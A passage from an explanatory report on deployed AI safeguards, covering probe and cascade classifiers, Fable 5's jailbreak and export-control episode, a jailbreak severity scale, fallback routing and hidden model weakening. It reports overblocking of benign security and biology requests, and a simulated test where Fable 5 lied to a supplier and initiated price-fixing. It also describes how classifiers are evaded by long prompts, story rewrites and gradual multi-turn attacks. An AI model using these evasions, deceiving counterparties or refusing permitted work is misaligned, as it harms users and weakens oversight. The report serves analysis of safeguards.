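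The gain in robustness is less certain. The final system's rate is based on a single vulnerability, found in 198,000 queries over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would expect to find between three and four in that many queries. Even at that rate, they would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming vulnerabilities turn up independently. Anthropic also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards between some of the tests, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

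The final system's refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% Anthropic measured on live traffic for its own version of the 2025 design. Anthropic describes the improvement as an 87% drop, but that compares the final system with an earlier figure of 0.38%, which came from a small sample and a classifier trained on different rules. The cascade without probes had a lower refusal rate than the final system.

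### Activation classifiers at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI added activation classifiers to two of its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, in July 2026. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the classifiers can pause an answer while a separate check decides whether it is harmful. If it is, the user gets no more of it; otherwise, the answer resumes. A false alarm from the classifiers only delays the answer briefly.

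OpenAI also runs a cascade on all GPT-5.6 conversations. The first stage sorts by topic, so it flags anything related to biology or cybersecurity, including a student's homework. The second stage is a safety reasoner, a language model that compares the answer with a written list of threats and blocks answers that are too dangerous. Anthropic's first stage is narrower and is meant to flag only harmful exchanges.

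On difficult test cases, OpenAI's system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content. In biology, checks on the prompt alone caught 87.7% and checks on the output caught 89.7%, so each caught cases that the other missed. OpenAI didn't report a false-positive rate, and its test cases differ from Anthropic's, so these results don't show which company has the better classifiers. They also don't measure how well the system holds up against determined attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, which had more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests.

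Google has published more detail about where probes fail. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. These probes judge only the request.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in whole code repositories, because a few harmful lines barely change the average of a huge prompt. The researchers' preferred probe, which takes a weighted average of every run of ten tokens and uses the highest result, missed 3%. Training an older type of probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times more expensive.

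Google's cascade lets a request through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and leaves only the cases in between to a language model. One such cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other classifiers because an attacker has little control over a model's activations. Google's results support this only in part. On a set of known jailbreaks, Google's preferred probe missed 2.4% of attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 8.7%. When another model rewrote each attack as part of a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Anthropic's probes also cover the answer, so they may catch a request disguised this way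 even if they missed it at first.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative, but the two rates are close to what Anthropic has reported for its systems.

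The classifier will catch 9.5 of the harmful exchanges on average, or about 10. It will also flag 0.05% of the other 999,990, which is about 500. Only about 2% of its alarms are therefore real. In general, if h is the share of exchanges that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

hd / (hd + (1 − h)f).

Better detection hardly changes this, because a perfect detection rate would add an average of half a real alarm per million exchanges. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and roughly 9% of alarms would be real. The share of real alarms also depends on who uses the service. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, the original classifier would raise 950 real alarms and still about 500 false ones.

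A host may therefore reasonably block an answer after one alarm, but should not close an account on the same evidence. Blocking 500 harmless answers in a million does little harm compared with releasing instructions for a nerve agent, whereas banning 500 customers to catch ten would be much harder to defend.

The same arithmetic shows why cascades are useful. If Anthropic had blocked everything its probe escalated, it would have refused 55,000 exchanges in every million. The second stage reduced that to about 500. Google's preferred probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of short, harmless requests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, which would be 7,000 in a million. Kramár and colleagues counted such errors ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set their thresholds, and every provider has to choose its own weighting. The second stage checks only what the first one escalates, so if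 the first stage fails to flag a tenth of harmful exchanges, the cascade can catch at most 90%.

### What classifiers can and cannot cover

Classifiers work best against harms that are narrow, easy to describe and severe. Chemical weapons meet all three conditions because few people have a legitimate need for help with the dangerous steps, experts can write down what those steps are, and the possible harm justifies a few hundred false alarms.

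For harms like this, a classifier can work better than further training of the main model. When Sharma and colleagues tried to train away harmful behaviour using successful attacks, the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. They could change a classifier's rules, generate new examples and retrain it without altering the main model. Probes are a little less independent of the main model because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI has to train its activation classifiers separately for each model, and a provider that retrains its main model should expect to update its probe.

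Cybersecurity requests are harder to classify because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. For Google's tests, experts wrote harmless prompts that resembled attacks, such as questions about how a past breach had worked or requests to review code for weaknesses. The preferred probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledges that this hinders some legitimate users.

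A blocking classifier is also a poor remedy for everyday faults such as flattery. It could learn to recognise excessive praise, but if it stopped the reply, a user who asked for an opinion on a haiku would get none. The main model has to write a better answer instead.

Other harms depend on facts missing from the exchange, such as who is asking and what they plan to do with the answer. More training data for the classifier would not supply these facts.

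An exchange classifier also cannot link the two questions about a car's ignition if they come in separate conversations. Gradual attacks are hard to catch even within one conversation. Google's preferred probe missed 26% of attacks that began innocently and became malicious over several turns. For Astra, OpenAI has given its monitors more context on accounts it considers high-risk, so they can catch some abuse that no single conversation would reveal.

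## Setting the classifier's threshold and changing it after release

After release, a provider can move a classifier's threshold, which reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, or the reverse. It can also retrain the classifier on better rules and examples, which may reduce both. Claude Fable 5 is a good case to study because Anthropic revised its classifiers for cybersecurity and then for biology in the summer of 2026 without changing the underlying model.

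### The safety margin

Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe. The classifiers therefore block some requests that Anthropic considers probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and most dangerous ones score above 70. A provider that blocks everything above 70 will miss the dangerous requests that score a little lower. If it blocks everything above 40 instead, it will catch most of those, but it will also block every harmless request in the safety margin, the range from 40 to 70.

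The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. Suppose a disguise lowers a request's score by 20 points. A dangerous request that would have scored 80 now scores 60, which gets it past a threshold of 70 but not past one of 40. With the threshold at 40, the disguise would still let through a request that would have scored 50, but that request was probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, as distinct from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one.

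Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It expected the false alarms to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. In the month before release, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

The results before launch were strong. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 complied with none of the single requests for help with cyberattacks that an outside partner sent it, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

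### Four classes of cyber request

A provider also has to decide which requests belong on each side of the threshold. In early July, Anthropic published the four classes of request that it trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to tell apart. "Dual use" means that the activity is useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Creating ransomware; sabotaging a water or power system | Block all of it |
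| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to assess its security); developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people with a legitimate purpose |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; installing security updates | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

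The first class includes techniques that defenders use regularly, such as ways of evading antivirus software. Anthropic prohibits them because they help attackers much more than defenders. In the second class, whether work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A classifier can't determine that from the conversation, so Anthropic gives professionals access through verification programmes.

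Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help find vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit, when other widely available models could also find them, since defenders need to fix them. It aims to block searches for vulnerabilities that those models would miss. This boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed. It is also hard to apply, because users who ask for a code review usually don't know yet what flaws the code contains.

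### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard meant to secretly weaken the model's help with developing advanced AI. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and that many others also criticized it. Anthropic had to change the safeguard by the evening of June 10, and switched to openly passing such requests to a less capable model.

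In an apology quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off. If its reasoning is right, a company that tells users about every intervention may need a wider safety margin, at least at first.

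On Friday, June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if researchers in the US could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern without details of the security concern. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, it suspended both models for everyone.

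The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin.

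Many security specialists agreed that the finding did not justify the order. SC Media reported that a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published an open letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. The group argued that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good", and that other models had similar capabilities. More than 120 people signed the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had advised on international export controls, called the restrictions "heavy handed". She had read the research on the bypass, though her copy came from Anthropic.

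Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, was more sceptical and pointed out how quickly people had got around a restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks. The two views are compatible, because someone can defeat a classifier and still get nothing that would help an attacker much.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. Anthropic says this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and,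 according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many more. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, so users got more false alarms and very little extra security. The change did allow Anthropic to sell the model again.

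Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* described the fix as a single filter, tuned to one technique, that ended an 18-day standoff. Training the classifier took less than 18 days, because that period also included talks with the government and outside testing. A provider can therefore close one known gap within weeks without retraining the main model.

The 99% figure applies only to that technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a different one. Even a 1% failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A host would therefore also need to notice repeated failed attempts.

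### Deciding how fast to respond

The agreement did not settle what would happen after the next jailbreak. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce. Anthropic argued that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. It drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for this purpose while working with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected defenders access to its strongest cyber models. Those partners include Amazon, whose researchers had reported the bypass.

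The scale has four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak that helps only novices scores lower than one that speeds up experts.
- **Breadth** is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and prompting skill somebody needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
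- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

Adding the four scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, a fix would take a long time or someone could combine the jailbreak with another unresolved one.

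*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

The rating also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else did. Today the same output would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

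For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid or banking system, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock, and it invites researchers to submit possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. A provider needs to rank jailbreaks by severity because a rushed fix can add false alarms, as the one in June did, and most findings are not severe enough to justify that.

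If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the Amazon finding would rate CJS-0, the level for informational findings. But the government treated it as a reason to restrict the model immediately. A shared scale would have helped only if both sides had agreed on the capability gain, which was what they disputed.

Another drawback of measuring capability gain against other tools is that the baseline rises as all models get better at hacking. A jailbreak could then rate low because several companies' models offer the same dangerous help, even though attackers could do more damage with it than they could a year earlier. Because the scale measures what one jailbreak adds, it is useful for deciding what to fix first but not for measuring the total risk.

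### Rewriting the biology rules

The biology classifiers started out even broader, blocking almost all biology queries when Fable 5 launched, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026). Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Anthropic previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It stopped trusting that approach, partly because its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. Anthropic reports that its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, did better than specialised protein models, although it had not explicitly trained them for the task. Researchers use such viruses to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design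 a dangerous virus.

It is hard to write a rule that separates legitimate uses from harmful ones. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Out of context, a request for help with that work could look like an attempt to make a poison.

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and described the permitted uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests across its products, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

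Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help them study biology, and health professionals can get more help with clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and said it would allow those uses through trusted access.

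In June, Anthropic extended a classifier to cover one more behaviour. In August it tried the more difficult task of making a classifier better at telling requests apart. The August update came about two months after launch, and the company says the rewrite took several weeks. That is much slower than editing a system prompt, but a company can't safely loosen a classifier for biological weapons until it has tested what the new version lets through.

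Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. It did not say how often either version missed such a request. The 85% figure shows that the service interrupts far fewer people, but not whether any of the requests it now allows are dangerous.

### The dispute over overblocking

Security professionals were among the first to complain about Fable 5's false alarms. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), security veteran Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user downgraded to the weaker model. He thought the filter reacted to keywords. Anthropic's classifiers are trained models, not keyword lists, but users can find it hard to tell the difference when the margin is wide enough. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so these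 blocks were errors by the company's own standards.

Users with biology questions had similar trouble. On the day after launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a downgrade. The question worked normally by the time the article came out.

Overblocking can also make people less safe. A defender who can't get help fixing a flaw may leave it open for longer, and an attacker can turn to a model with weaker safeguards. CyberScoop reports that the signatories of the open letter described Fable 5's guardrails as a source of humour among security workers, who could not get the model to do basic defensive tasks.

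Anthropic answered that it would otherwise have had to release the model later. At launch, the company's Dianne Na Penn told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards might block some benign requests at first and that Anthropic was working to improve them. The company had wanted to make the model generally available as soon as it safely could. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary safety margin, since customers could still use Fable 5 for everything else, but it would be weaker if the false alarms had continued unchanged for months.

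Anthropic continued to reduce false alarms. It released Fable 5.1 on September 1, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic also advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, which may be the August improvement counted again. By then the false alarms had a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

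In November, Anthropic reported about 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1 in early testing. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and the company says the safeguards are just as robust as before. These figures are weaker evidence than the August update of what a provider can achieve by revising a classifier alone, because Fable 5.1 and 5.2 are new models.

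Some false alarms remain. Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, describes an independent evaluation in which Fable 5.2 passed the weaker model a request about a plan for making an application more secure. Blocks also affect work outside security and biology. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where their safeguards intervened.

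### Who checks the figures

Nearly all the numbers here come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in reporting strong safeguards and few false alarms. CAISI's tests of the cyber safeguards are the main outside check on the June revision, but the public knows their result mostly through Anthropic's summary. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

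Critics of the suspension wanted a better public process. The open letter asked the government to commit to a new way of assessing AI risk. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that some export restrictions on advanced models might be justified, but only under clear rules and consistent standards, and he called on Congress to write them into law. In its statement on the order, Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

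Anthropic has since promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. It will also share the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks. To judge a revision like the one in August, testers would need to run the same harmful and harmless requests through the old and new classifiers, then publish how often each one missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones. A fall in blocks alone wouldn't show that the classifier had improved, because a provider can reduce blocks just by raising the threshold.

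## Sending a request to a different model

A provider can change which model answers in several ways. Fallback passes a flagged request to another model. Topic routing sends all requests on a subject to a model the provider considers better suited, even when the user has asked for nothing forbidden. OpenAI did this in 2025 with emotional conversations in ChatGPT. A provider can also keep a product's name but replace the model behind it. Each of these is a silent model swap if the provider doesn't tell users that a different model is answering.

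### Where flagged Claude requests go

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, flagged requests about hacking or biology went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer Opus models with their own classifiers, and where a flagged request goes now depends on its subject. The table shows the scheme for Anthropic's apps in autumn 2026, based on its articles *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

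| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Developing frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Fallback or block | Block | Block |

Anthropic sends a flagged request to a model that is generally capable but weaker in the request's subject. It sends Fable 5's flagged biology requests to Opus 5, which knows less biology and could give a malicious user less help. It doesn't send Fable 5's flagged hacking requests to Opus 5, because Opus 5 is good enough at hacking to need a fallback itself.

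Somebody could extract a model's reasoning and use it to train a copy of the model, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 lists attempts to extract reasoning among the requests that may fall back to another model. But Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, recommends no fallback model for such attempts and advises changing the prompt instead.

In the apps, users see a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the classifier again, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that the conversation pauses instead and they decide what to do.

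The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A request to summarize a folder could therefore be sent to Opus 4.8 because one of the documents describes an exploit.

Through the API, a flagged request gets a refusal unless the developer has set up fallback. The refusal usually includes the category that triggered it, such as "cyber" or "bio". The API returns it as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. Developers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or list up to three of their own, so they can use only models they have tested. The response then identifies the model that answered and lists each attempt.

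Fallback can also begin partway through an answer. If the API is streaming, the second model continues from the text the first one has written. The switch therefore limits only what the user gets from that point on, and the user keeps anything the stronger model has already revealed.

### How OpenAI changed its approach

OpenAI used automatic fallback in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having high cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable of hacking. They could reroute a whole account, and its owner could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a trusted access programme.

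When the rerouting began, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a notice, although OpenAI planned to add one to its other products within days. API customers could check their request logs for the name of the model that answered.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI switched to pausing the answer for a second check. While waiting, a Codex user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that doesn't use this check. OpenAI promises not to use the check to switch models without telling the user. For its specialised cyber models, OpenAI now returns an error when it blocks an API request, and may suspend access if suspicious activity continues.

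Automatic fallback is more convenient for users whose requests are flagged by mistake, because they get an answer without doing anything. OpenAI's newer approach may leave them with no answer, but they won't mistake a weaker model's work for that of the model they chose.

### ChatGPT's emotional conversations

In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies came from a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a safety router (quoted in Willison, 2025). The router could send a message to GPT-5 or a reasoning model when the conversation touched on a sensitive or emotional topic. It decided separately for each message, so the model could change and then change back within one conversation. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active only if they asked.

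Turley said the other models were designed to handle such conversations with extra care. He compared the system to the one OpenAI already used to send difficult questions to its reasoning models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had first described the routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", a much narrower category than emotional topics in general.

A technical review by a user called Lex found that harmless personal messages often went to a stricter model, "gpt-5-chat-safety". Questions about ChatGPT's own persona or awareness also triggered the switch. Other users reported similar results, though none of this shows how often the router made mistakes. Critics called the system patronising and complained that OpenAI didn't explain when or why it switched models. They also thought the system didn't clearly separate protecting children from restricting everyone.

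OpenAI had a serious reason to intervene, because some people had become strongly attached to GPT-4o and the faulty update of April 2025 had shown how much harm the model's flattery could do. Routing let OpenAI keep GPT-4o available while sending the conversations where its behavior could do the most harm to a different model.

The second model in this routing was chosen for how it behaves, unlike the one in Anthropic's fallback. Routing can therefore make up for a disposition the first model lacks, if the provider already has a model with that disposition. Somebody still has to train that model, and the router has to detect the conversations that need it.

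The lack of notice was a separate choice, because OpenAI could have labelled the rerouted replies without changing the router. Its later promise about GPT-5.6 covers only the option to retry with a faster model during a cybersecurity or biology check.

### The same name, a different model

Fable 5 briefly had a hidden safeguard that weakened its help with developing advanced AI. This safeguard changed the model without sending the request to a different one. Anthropic later removed the system card's original description of the safeguard, but Willison (2026) preserved it. The description lists three possible methods: modifying the prompt, using steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra or selected weights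 and leaves the rest unchanged. With any of these methods, the user would still be talking to Fable 5, but to a deliberately weakened version.

Weakening a model this way can have side effects. The revised edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The version Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress.

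Some of the criticism came from people who usually support safety measures. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who thought the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a research group, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

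A provider can also replace the model for everyone who uses a product. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, but Codex and ChatGPT Work stayed on the older version, so the same name referred to two models on the same day. OpenAI announced the update, and *GPT-5.6* (2026) calls the versions "July" and "August". But a user who wrote down only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not know later which one had answered.

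An API model name can also be an alias, which the provider can point at different models. For OpenAI's cyber models, the model behind an alias can change over time and depends on the customer's access, so two companies could send the same name and reach different models.

### Detecting a swap from the answers

A customer who suspects a swap can save a set of answers, ask the same questions later and compare the results. A model can give different answers to the same question, so the customer needs enough answers to tell a real change from chance.

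Suppose the original model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and the substitute answers 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the customer needs about n answers from before the suspected swap and n from after it, where

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of correct answers. If p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.70, n is about 290, which a company could collect in an afternoon.

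Detection is much harder when the provider swaps only some requests. If 5% of them go to the weaker model, the overall share of correct answers falls from 80% to 79.5%, and the required sample size n rises to about 101,000. Anthropic's hidden safeguard affected roughly 0.03% of traffic, so a random sample of questions would have had almost no chance of revealing it.

Testing is much easier for someone who can guess the trigger. Someone who suspected that Fable 5 held back on building AI training systems could have sent it only such tasks. But they would also have needed answers from the unweakened model for comparison, and the public had never had access to that model. An open-weight model is easier to check because anyone can run the published weights and compare the results with what a hosting company returns.

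Even a clear difference doesn't prove that the provider changed the model, because a new system prompt or a change in the surrounding software can also alter the answers. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had become worse after the company quietly changed it. They could not have determined from the answers alone whether the weights had changed as well.

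Asking the model is easier, and ChatGPT was supposed to name the active model on request. That helps an ordinary user who trusts the provider, but it isn't an independent check.

### What still depends on the models

Fallback keeps the stronger model's extra capability from being used on a flagged request, but the user still gets the second model's answer. If Opus 4.8 can write an exploit and doesn't refuse, sending the request to it won't prevent the exploit. Opus 4.8 has its own classifiers, which may stop the request, but the provider still has to train the model to refuse harmful requests that the classifiers miss.

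Anthropic tested this combination of models and safeguards before launch. An automated investigator tried to get help with misuse from Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in about 440 sessions each. All three ran behind Anthropic's classifiers, with Fable 5's usual fallback in place. Anthropic found Fable 5 less susceptible to misuse overall than the other two. But more than half of Fable 5's conversations fell back to Opus 4.8, so its score reflects both models.

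In the main audit, which left out these safeguards, the underlying model was about as susceptible to misuse as Opus 4.8, so the improvement probably came mostly from the classifiers and the fallback. The comparison is rough because the test with safeguards used fewer scenarios and a shorter session limit.

Fallback doesn't help when no classifier flags a request. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending business against other models, and none of its requests triggered fallback. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had offered lower prices. It was also the only model to initiate price-fixing, which it had described in its reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Classifiers for hacking or biology aren't designed to detect either behavior. The instructions had encouraged ruthlessness by threatening to shut down the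 less profitable agents, so the test doesn't show how often Fable 5 would do this in real work.

Performance on harmless work also drops when that work triggers the switch. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding in a command-line environment, the same underlying model scored 88.0% as Mythos 5 but 84.3% as Fable 5, because 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts moved to Opus 4.8 and stayed there. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% by itself, so Fable 5 kept only about a third of Mythos 5's lead over it. Other coding work was hardly affected. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Fable 5 scored 95%.

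### Secrecy and the user's need to know

A visible fallback immediately shows attackers that a classifier flagged their prompt, so they can reword it until the notice stops appearing. If the fallback is hidden, they can't be sure whether they have beaten the safeguard, and they may waste time on a poor answer. Anthropic gave a version of this argument for its hidden safeguard, but in the statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company concluded that users should know which safeguards are in place and why.

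Honest users are worse off when a model's answers are weakened secretly. If they are told that a classifier flagged a request, they can rephrase it, apply for trusted access or use another product. Otherwise they may build on a weakened answer without knowing it, and they can't report the false alarm. Attackers have more reason than most customers to run the repeated comparisons that would expose the weakening, so they may discover it first.

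A provider could limit the feedback by always naming the model that answered but not the rule that triggered the switch. Attackers would still learn that they had been flagged, but would have less to guide their next attempt. Anthropic's API usually also returns a category and a short explanation, which helps developers fix false alarms but also helps anyone testing which requests trigger the switch.

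Researchers need to know which model answered because their results depend on it. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring the service customers get, including refusals and fallbacks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Other evaluators could report different scores for the same model depending on whether they counted a blocked task as a failure or let Opus 4.8 try it.

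Even with full notice, repeating a test takes care, because a different model may answer the second time. Anthropic's recommended fallback model can change without any change to the developer's code. Its API also stores a record of which conversations have fallen back for about an hour, and can send later requests in them straight to the fallback model. And since Anthropic loosened the biology classifiers in August, Fable 5 may now answer a question that Opus answered in June.

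Researchers can control some of this by choosing the fallback model themselves. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a setting for this. Researchers should also record the date and which model gave each answer, because the same questions may go to different models a month later.

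## Detecting abuse across an account

A classifier judges one exchange, or at most one conversation. A host can also review everything an account has sent over days or weeks, then warn, restrict or ban the account. This is called account-level enforcement. The host can change its enforcement rules without retraining the model, but it needs stored data and a reliable way to tell users apart.

### Patterns that single requests hide

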